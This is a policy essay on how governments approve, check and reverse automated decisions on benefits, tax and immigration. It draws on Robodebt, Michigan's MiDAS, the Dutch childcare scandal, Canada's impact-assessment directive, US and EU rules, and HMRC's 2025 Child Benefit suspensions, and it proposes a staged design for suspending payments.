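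*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies publish their risk assessments, withhold only what would clearly harm enforcement, and be willing to retire tools that do not work. The SEC could start by publishing how often examiners find serious violations at firms the software selected and at firms chosen at random. Those rates would help Congress and the public judge the tool without showing offenders how to avoid it.

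## How do benefits, tax and immigration agencies assign and check automated decisions?

An SEC case passes through several officials, and often a court, before anyone pays a penalty. Benefits, tax and immigration agencies can often act first, so people lose money or are refused a visa and then have to appeal. Many of them cannot afford a lawyer.

### Robodebt and the advice that went nowhere

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover money it believed it had overpaid to welfare recipients as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced the idea to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits.

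The tax office knew what people had earned in a year, but their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. Human Services estimated fortnightly earnings by income averaging, which spreads annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly claims the full $500 for the other 13. Her $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $50. The program would therefore calculate an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she would be told to repay $5,850 that she didn't owe.

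Averaging is reliable only when earnings are steady, which is unusual for people who move on and off benefits. Under the program, the government asked people to check their figures, but it used the average if they did not answer or could not find payslips from years earlier. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), and several people took their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts.

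In 2014, before the robodebt scheme began, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was concerned that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. Jason Ryman, a director, shared her concerns but felt time pressure to move the proposal forward, as Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

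The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked lawyers about averaging, and in November 2014 they advised that it "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time, according to the Law Society Journal. A brief in February 2015 told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet said it would not. The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask about the change, a finding he rejects. In August 2018 an outside law firm again advised that averaging was unlawful, and Social Services left that advice in draft.

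Meanwhile, claimants were winning appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn a debt. Human Services accepted the results in those cases but "felt free to reject the reasoning" and kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal published its second-level decisions but usually not its first-level ones. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the rulings would have become public if either department had appealed. By not appealing, the government lost only the individual debts that were overturned and avoided the publicity.

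The manager of the department's appeals branch had read neither a key ruling nor the 2014 advice. She told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, though the staff had other work. A count of losses on the same legal ground would have been enough to refer the issue to senior officials, without anyone reading every decision. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may mean that a system needs to be redesigned or shut down. A low rate is weaker evidence that a system works well, since many people never appeal.

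The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The government stopped using income averaging shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. Better reporting lines alone would not have solved the problem. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Her 57 recommendations included a body to monitor automated decisions across government (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

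### Michigan and the Netherlands

American states often use AI as a gatekeeper in welfare, as Dedyaev observes, but simpler software can do the same job. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to compare claims with employers' records. When the two disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could rule that they had committed fraud without any official reading the case. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

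Michigan later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found 93% of the fraud findings wrong. The fault was that the software treated a failure to reply as fraud by default. Silence doesn't prove an intention to cheat, since the person may have moved house or stopped using an account. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline for an appeal had passed. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court let victims sue for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

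The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, used a risk model to select applications for checks. For years, the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the selected cases and parents could go to court, but officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors, which could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros.

The highest administrative court was independent and could have stopped the reclaims, but it accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed the government, parliament and the judges, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The model influenced whom officials checked, but the harshness came from the law and how officials read it, so a fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly without reducing it.

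### How Canada scores a system

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat and in effect since April 2019, sets who must approve a system according to an estimate of how much harm it could do. The directive covers technology that assists officials as well as technology that replaces them, so a department cannot avoid it by having an officer sign each decision.

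The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for completing a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. Let R be the risk score and M the safeguards score. The final score is

S = 0.85R if M is at least 80% of 77, and S = R otherwise.

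The department then expresses S as a percentage of 169 to find the impact level. The table lists the main requirements from the 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Outside experts | Who decides a case | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
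| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A person | Deputy head, the civil servant who runs the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The Canadian government amended the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*). A draft of those changes, in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), made the assistant deputy minister responsible for approval at Levels I and II. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper from November, still reports that a person must make the final decision at Levels III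 and IV.

Suppose the fictional benefits agency were Canadian and its fraud program scored 92 points for risk and 61 for safeguards. The safeguards score is 79% of the maximum, just too low to reduce the risk score. The final score stays at 92, or 54% of the maximum, which puts the program at Level III. An outside expert must review it, the deputy head must approve it, and a caseworker must make every final decision.

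If the agency earns one more point for safeguards, perhaps by consulting another group, its safeguards score passes 80%. The final score drops to 78.2, or 46%, and the program moves to Level II. The program may then suspend payments without a caseworker, and under the 2023 text it doesn't need the deputy head's approval. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but in this case it lets the agency drop the most important one, the caseworker's involvement.

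The weights are also debatable. Questions about the effects on people and the type of decision together carry 60 points, or 36% of the total. A system could score the maximum on both and still be at Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere, though this is unlikely in practice. But a crude rule such as income averaging would score low on the questions about complex algorithms while doing great harm. Departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious when the question is about safeguards, but it counts an unexamined risk as a small one.

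The main argument for the questionnaire is that departments must publish the results, so a claimants' group can point to a wrong answer, which it could not do with an official's private judgement. Departments must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The outside experts are less independent than the name suggests, because the department selects them (Government of Canada, 2025) and one may be a paid contractor.

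Some Canadian systems use people where an error would do the most harm. For visitor visas, software can approve part of a routine application, but only an officer can refuse an application. A published Government of Canada assessment describes an employment insurance model that ranks cases by priority for officers, with random manual checks as a safeguard. Those checks matter because a low ranking can harm someone by delaying their case, even though the model makes no formal decision.

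### Do Canadian departments comply?

There is little evidence on compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of published assessments among the directive's problems. The 2023 amendments then required departments to publish the assessment and the experts' findings before launching a system. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

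In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI, with 409 systems in 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all the entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries contained a lot about technical capabilities but little about staff training, uncertainty or how much discretion officials had. The study covered the register, not the offices that use the systems, so staff may have been trained even where an entry doesn't mention it. But outsiders cannot tell from the register whether officials making Level III decisions do more than approve the system's output.

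The directive's 2023 text did not list checking compliance among the secretariat's duties. Staff of the secretariat's chief information officer now oversee compliance, so the directive is enforced from within the same government that must follow it. The Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that Canada's financial administration law allows, but the directive sets no fixed penalty.

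### What M-25-21 requires

The American rules are in memorandum M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum. Under these rules, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. AI that controls access to government benefits is presumed to be high-impact, though an agency can document why a particular use is not.

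Agencies must meet seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test it before use;
- complete an impact assessment, with an independent review inside the agency and the signature of the official who accepts the risk;
- monitor its performance and harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
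- consult users and the public, where appropriate.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system by finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. Small pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so has a reason to grant waivers.

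Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them. Compliance since then is hard to judge from outside because agencies assess themselves and do not have to release the tests or the impact assessments. They publish inventories of their AI, but an inventory that marks every practice as complete does not show whether the agency was careful. The phrase "principal basis" also lets a benefits office avoid the requirements in much the same way as the SEC, by calling the score mere background.

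### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 improved on the protection in the earlier data protection directive, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025).

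The GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions has three exceptions: the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Government agencies mostly rely on the last. German tax offices, for example, may issue an assessment entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. A taxpayer can supply that reason by writing in a special field on the return, which takes the case out of automatic processing. This trigger for human review is unusual because the person affected controls it.

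The word "solely" seemed to leave the gap that Green describes, where an official signs whatever the program proposes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

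The same reasoning probably applies to a benefits office whose caseworkers stop payments almost every time a score passes 80. Their frequent agreement with the score proves little by itself, so a court would also need to know what else they read and whether they could have decided otherwise.

In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision (Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit*). The explanation must cover the process and rules actually used. If these include trade secrets, the company must give them to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see (Ísland.is' *Obligation to inform in automatic decision-making* (2025)). Eric Loomis had no such procedure available when he challenged his COMPAS score in Wisconsin.

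These protections may change. EU governments were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR in April 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Explanatory Note*, 2026). Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, it has generally allowed fully automated decisions with safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026).

### Oversight duties that start in December 2027

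The EU's AI Act adds duties for the makers and users of high-risk systems. Its list of these systems includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, and to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. Ordinary tax assessments are not on the list.

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs and, before first use, assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. These general duties don't require a person to approve each decision, though the Act has stricter rules for biometric identification.

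These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the law that delayed the rules on face recognition postponed them too. The European Parliament approved the delay on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (McGinley, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Shumaker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The rules for the listed uses, including benefits and immigration, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so some claimants could wait much longer.

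### Who must sign, and who outside can reverse?

| | Who signs for the system | Who decides a case | Who outside can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Deputy head at Level III, ministers at Level IV | A person at Levels III and IV | Tribunals and courts |
| United States | The official who accepts the risk; the chief AI officer for a waiver | No general rule | Appeal bodies and courts |
| European Union | No set rank | A person, unless an exception applies | Courts; data protection authorities |

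Canada's rules are the clearest about who must sign, because they require a more senior official as the expected harm rises. The American memorandum also requires a signature but lets the agency choose who signs. In Europe, an agency must assign competent overseers but does not need approval from anyone as senior as a Canadian deputy head.

Bodies outside the agency can mostly reverse decisions only one case at a time. In Australia, tribunals cancelled individual claimants' debts while the program sent out thousands more. Courts can rule on the method itself, but only if someone brings a case and the government loses it in public. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, American claimants have also had a constitutional right to a hearing before an agency ends their welfare payments.

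Much of the newer regulation would not have covered a scheme like Robodebt, because income averaging is a fixed rule written by people. M-25-21 does not count such software as AI, and the EU's AI Act largely excludes it. Canada's directive would cover it, but the leaders of the government that wanted the savings would approve it. Article 22, which applies to automated decisions of any kind, would also cover it, and a European data protection authority could ban the averaging for everyone without waiting for a claimant to appeal. But the authority might act late, as in the Netherlands, where it published its findings on the childcare benefits in July 2020, years after parents had begun to lose their money.

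## Which military checks can civilian government adopt?

Courts and data protection authorities usually review a benefits scheme only after it has stopped people's payments, so the agency has to catch most faults itself. Armed forces rely on seven internal checks that an agency might copy. Each depends on a condition of military life that a government office may lack.

| Check | What makes it work in the armed forces | Do civilian agencies meet the condition? |
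|---|---|---|
| Senior approval before use | Officials approve a defined weapon, and a substantial change sends it back to them | Seldom. Staff can change a form or a data source in an afternoon. Canada's levels come closest |
| Authority that rises with expected harm | Planners estimate harm in one unit, civilian deaths, and people above them can refuse | Partly. Agencies have the ranks, but their harm comes in many small losses. Judges have no ranks above them |
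| Two-person rule | The action is rare, and both people can verify something definite, such as a launch code | Not for daily casework, but yes for rare steps such as restarting a program |
| Legal advice before action | A lawyer sees the file before the strike, and the commander may be personally liable | Partly. Agencies have lawyers and more time, but leaders can leave unwelcome advice in draft |
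| Realistic testing | Testers try the finished weapon in realistic conditions, and some of them report outside their service | Largely, because old cases supply known answers. Independent testers are often missing |
| Stop authority | An operator watches the system and can break off an engagement | Staff often lack the power, although stopping is usually safer than in battle |
| Investigation afterwards | The equipment keeps recordings, and investigators can get them | Where records exist, yes. Auditors and courts can also publish what they find |

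### What is different about civilian decisions

Notice and appeal bring in the person who knows most about the case, which none of the seven military checks does. A benefits agency can write to the claimant and wait a month for an answer, and the law often requires it to, whereas military planners cannot ask a building's occupants whether it is still a barracks. A crew facing an incoming missile has a minute to act, but the agency usually has time to wait because a benefit paid in error costs only a little more each week.

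Civilian power is divided, so a minister's approval settles less than a commander's. A commander's approval normally determines whether a strike goes ahead, but the legislature decides who may receive a benefit, and a court can overturn a minister's reading of the law. Approval from a more senior official could not have given Robodebt the legal basis it lacked.

### A scheme that suspended first

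A recent British case shows which checks an agency can miss. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most claimants have to live in the UK, and some who move abroad do not tell HMRC. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC and the Home Office compared 200,000 claimants with flight records. Where the records suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more, experienced staff checked whether an employer in Britain was still paying the person, and dropped the 12% of matches where one was. The National Audit Office, which audits government for Parliament, reports in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC then suspended 3,656 payments and found 61% of those claimants ineligible.

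The full scheme began in August 2025 with a different procedure. HMRC had to use temporary staff, who could not carry out the employment check, so it moved the check to the end. It also sent people who had flown to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. A workshop of operational and policy staff made both decisions. The flight records also covered five years instead of one, an accidental change that HMRC noticed only after the scheme had started.

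HMRC suspended 23,794 payments. Its chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament that about 14,400 of the claimants affected were eligible and about 9,300 were not. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly out and come home by road through Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants affected were eligible.

The National Audit Office reports that HMRC had appointed no senior owner for the scheme. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but HMRC did not have to tell it about changes to the procedure. HMRC then did not use the procedure it had tested in the pilot. A rule like the Pentagon's, which requires a new review for substantial changes, would have alerted someone senior to the missing employment check. A person made every suspension but, without the employment records, had little chance of spotting a mistake.

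HMRC also lacked a rule for stopping. Calls from claimants came to 4% of open enquiries in the week beginning 15 September and 13% two weeks later. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and stopped only at the end of the month. A rule that halted new cases after the first week in which calls exceeded 12% of open enquiries would have prevented roughly 14,000 of the suspensions. That threshold is chosen with hindsight, but an agency can set one in advance and adjust it.

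A military-style threshold for each case would not have helped. At the current rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, a family that waits six weeks for payment is about £162 short, and no official would refer a loss of that size to a minister. If all 14,400 eligible families had one child and waited six weeks, they would be £2.3 million short in total. An agency therefore has to add up the losses it expects from a rule across all the families affected, much as commanders count the deaths they expect from a strike.

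HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, with a month's notice before any suspension and the employment check back at the beginning. At first it took on only 50 new cases a week and checked all of them for quality. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, almost half of which involved ineligible claimants, according to Marks. This is weak evidence for the new design, but the early figure may understate how well HMRC chose the cases, because eligible people tend to answer first. In the original scheme, the share of closed cases that involved ineligible claimants rose from 8% by December to 39% by July. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million first forecast.

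### What armies can learn from courts

The armed forces can also learn from civilian government. In *Predicting Enemies*, Deeks (2018) asked what the American courts' experience with risk scores could teach the military. She expected the military to build similar tools to decide whom to detain, where to patrol and whom to attack. The parallel is closest for detention. The United States held at least 150,000 people during its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and its officers had to assess whether many of them were still dangerous.

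Her first lesson is about data. Researchers trained one bail model on more than 500,000 defendants in New York City and tested it on 200,000 others. An army that has just entered a country has no comparable data, and its programmers may misread the data it has. In Yemen, for instance, many men carry weapons, so a gun is a weaker sign of danger there than an American programmer might assume.

Deeks also expected soldiers to trust a machine's advice more readily than judges do, because soldiers work under greater time pressure and are more comfortable with technology. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, which gives some reason to doubt this, although nobody compared the cadets with judges. Deeks recommended that officers treat a prediction as one piece of intelligence among several, retest the tools periodically, and tell the public which laws and policies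 govern them.

She argues in her article that armies should learn from the courts, but in 2018 she had found no evidence that the US military was studying the courts' tools. The courts had not solved the problem of secret formulas either, but their failures were public. Eric Loomis could take his complaint to a state supreme court, and anyone can read the judgment. A detainee abroad may never learn that a score exists, in which case he cannot challenge it and the army holding him loses a way to find its errors.

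### Objections to the military model

A common objection to hierarchy is that it teaches people to defer. Robodebt supports this objection, because two officials had doubts before the scheme began, but their chain of command led to a government that wanted the savings. HMRC had the opposite problem. It told the National Audit Office that its staff had felt empowered to change the procedure themselves, and its internal auditors found that nobody had formally assessed the risk. Escalation helps with faults that leaders would want to know about, but staff also need a way to report faults that leaders would rather ignore to an auditor outside the agency, and someone must be willing to use it.

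Hierarchy can also spread blame, because each extra signature gives everyone another person to blame. A sergeant, a prosecutor and a magistrate all approved the request to arrest Robert Williams. An agency can make blame harder to shift by having each person sign for something different: the caseworker for the facts, the lawyer for the legal power, and one named director for the whole scheme. Naming a director lets a legislature know whom to question, but it is less certain that it improves decisions. Knight Capital's chief executive signed for controls that nobody had examined properly.

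The objection about secrecy has a recent British example. The Ministry of Defence built and ran its own scheme to relocate Afghans who had worked with British forces. In 2022 an official sent out a spreadsheet that seemed to cover about 150 applicants but also held details from more than 18,500 other applications. A court order kept the breach secret for almost two years, including from members of the Defence Committee. In its report, quoted in Professional Security's *MPs on Afghan data breach*, the committee blamed the ministry for quickly building a sensitive casework system when immigration was not its core business. The committee's chair said that secrecy had become "a shield against proper accountability".

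The ministry had a real reason for secrecy at first, because the Taliban could have used the list to find people. But it also wrongly refused hundreds of applicants, according to EIN's *New report finds Afghans who worked with UK forces left in danger*. It could have protected the list without hiding how it decided cases. A benefits agency can adopt escalation rules without adopting military secrecy. It can publish who decides, at what threshold and how often they are wrong, and privately show an auditor the few details that would help a fraudster. The Public Accounts Committee has asked the ministry for a similar arrangement that would give the committee and the chief auditor enough information in time to do their work.

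The evidence is strongest for the last objection, that extra approvals become signatures without scrutiny. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second person had no measurable effect on errors. A second signature on each of HMRC's suspensions would probably have changed little, because both officials would have seen the same flight records. An extra approval is worth having only if the second person brings new information or has few enough cases to investigate each one.

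Other civilian fields handle this better than the armed forces do. Crootof and colleagues describe how American rail regulators require companies to write down their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare those assumptions with experience. Crootof and colleagues also warn that such heavy regulation may be harder to justify where mistakes are not fatal. Writing down an assumption takes very little effort, though. A benefits agency could state that its reviewers will correct 60% of wrong proposals, and then measure how many they do correct.

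### A design for suspending benefits

Suppose the benefits agency wants a program that proposes suspending payments, perhaps because records suggest that a claimant has moved or found a job. Its 17 reviewers can read about 200 proposals a day if each takes half an hour, so the program may make no more than that. Payments continue in any case that nobody has read. The agency's figures are again invented.

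| Level | What it may decide | What it must send upward |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Which cases to propose | Every proposal |
| Caseworker | Close the case, send a notice or, once the notice has expired, suspend half the payment for 30 days | Cases where the claimant disputes the facts, is ill or disabled, or needs the money for rent or food |
| Supervisor | Suspend the whole payment for 30 days, and renew once with new evidence | Any rule or data source behind more than 100 suspensions in a month |
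| Director | Approve the program, its data, its letters and any change to them | Anything that needs a new legal power, which only the legislature can give |

Before the director approves the program, a lawyer writes an opinion on whether the agency has the legal power to use it. The auditor gets a copy, so nobody can leave the opinion in draft. Staff test the program on old cases and then on 50 live cases a week, and check every one. If they change the procedure afterwards, they repeat the live test.

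Each proposal then follows a timetable:

1. A caseworker checks at least one record that the program did not use. If the doubt remains, the caseworker sends a one-page letter that explains it. The claimant has 28 days to reply by phone, online or by post, and the payment continues.
2. If there is no reply after 14 days, the agency tries another way of reaching the claimant. Silence alone never justifies a suspension, as it did in Michigan, so the caseworker also needs evidence from a second source.
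3. After the 28 days, an official has five working days to decide. If nobody does, the payment continues and the case goes to a supervisor. After another five days without a decision, the proposal lapses.
4. A supervisor may suspend a payment at once in an emergency, such as a stolen identity. A second supervisor must examine the evidence separately within two working days, or the payment resumes. This is rare enough for the two-person rule to work.

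Continuing to pay costs money when the claimant is in fact ineligible. Let q be the share of proposals that are right, L the money the agency loses for good by waiting, and H the harm of wrongly suspending someone. If a notice lets eligible people clear up the doubt, waiting is better when

(1 − q)H > qL.

In HMRC's first rollout, the program was right about 39% of the time (q = 0.39). Four weeks of Child Benefit for one child is about £108. Even if HMRC could never recover that money, waiting was better if a wrongful suspension did more than £69 of harm. Losing a month's payment and having to collect bank statements and a doctor's letter to get it back is probably worse than that. If a program were right 95% of the time, the harm would have to exceed about £2,060 for waiting to be better, and suspending first would be easier to defend.

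The record for each case holds the program's usual log, the caseworker's other evidence, the claimant's reply and the result of any appeal. The agency must also be able to search these records. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how many people had received the 14-page letter, or how long it took on average to restore a payment. Monthly results by region would have drawn attention to Northern Ireland, where nine in ten suspended claimants were eligible.

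Any caseworker can halt new notices of one type until the end of the next working day. A supervisor then decides whether to resume them, and the halt continues if no decision is made. The program also halts automatically when calls exceed a set share of open cases, or when the share of wrong proposals rises ten percentage points above the share in the live test. For this comparison, staff must use cases of the same age, because eligible people answer first. Only the director can restart the program after an automatic halt, and a second official must confirm that the fault is gone.

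Finally, a claimant can appeal to a tribunal that the agency neither appoints nor pays. If the appeal arrives within a month of the decision, the payment resumes until the tribunal rules. To prevent another Robodebt, the agency must count how many cases it loses on each legal ground. After three losses on the same ground, it must either stop applying the rule to anyone or appeal to a higher court, which will settle the point in public.

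This design would let some ineligible people collect an extra month or two of payments, and a few would never repay them. It also offers limited protection against a government determined to keep an unlawful scheme, since ministers could ask the legislature to abolish the appeal, though they would have to do so openly.

### Why a bail judge needs something else

If a court applied the same design to a judge's bail decisions, the first part to fail would be the default that nothing changes. That default keeps money coming to a claimant, but it would keep someone under arrest in a cell, and 28 days' notice would mean 28 days in jail. Releasing everyone whose case had missed a deadline would be safe for most people charged with shoplifting, but not for a man accused of trying to kill his wife.

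The levels of authority also fail, because a judge has no superior to send a case to and should not have one. The state is one of the parties, so if a judge needed a senior official's permission to release someone, the state would be deciding its own case. A daily limit on cases does not work either, because people under arrest cannot wait until a reviewer is free.

A panel of judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers could still have command over the tool. The panel could approve the scoring table and the grid of recommendations, test both on local cases every year, and withdraw them if they perform badly. The court could keep working after a withdrawal because judges would decide without a score, as they did before.

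In an individual case, argument between opposing lawyers replaces the chain of officials. Both lawyers receive the score and the facts behind it before the hearing. If they disagree about a fact that would change the recommendation, the judge must settle it before looking at the score. A judge who orders detention must name the facts about this defendant that justify it, and the defendant can ask for a prompt hearing before another judge.

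The deadline applies to the court instead of the defendant, so a judge has to hear every case within 24 hours, including at weekends. If no judge is available, people charged with listed minor offences go home with a court date. For serious violence, neither automatic release nor automatic detention is acceptable, so the court has to pay for a duty judge. It also has to ensure that a defence lawyer is present, because a defendant who has just spent the night in a cell is unlikely to notice that the form counts a court date missed by someone else with the same name.
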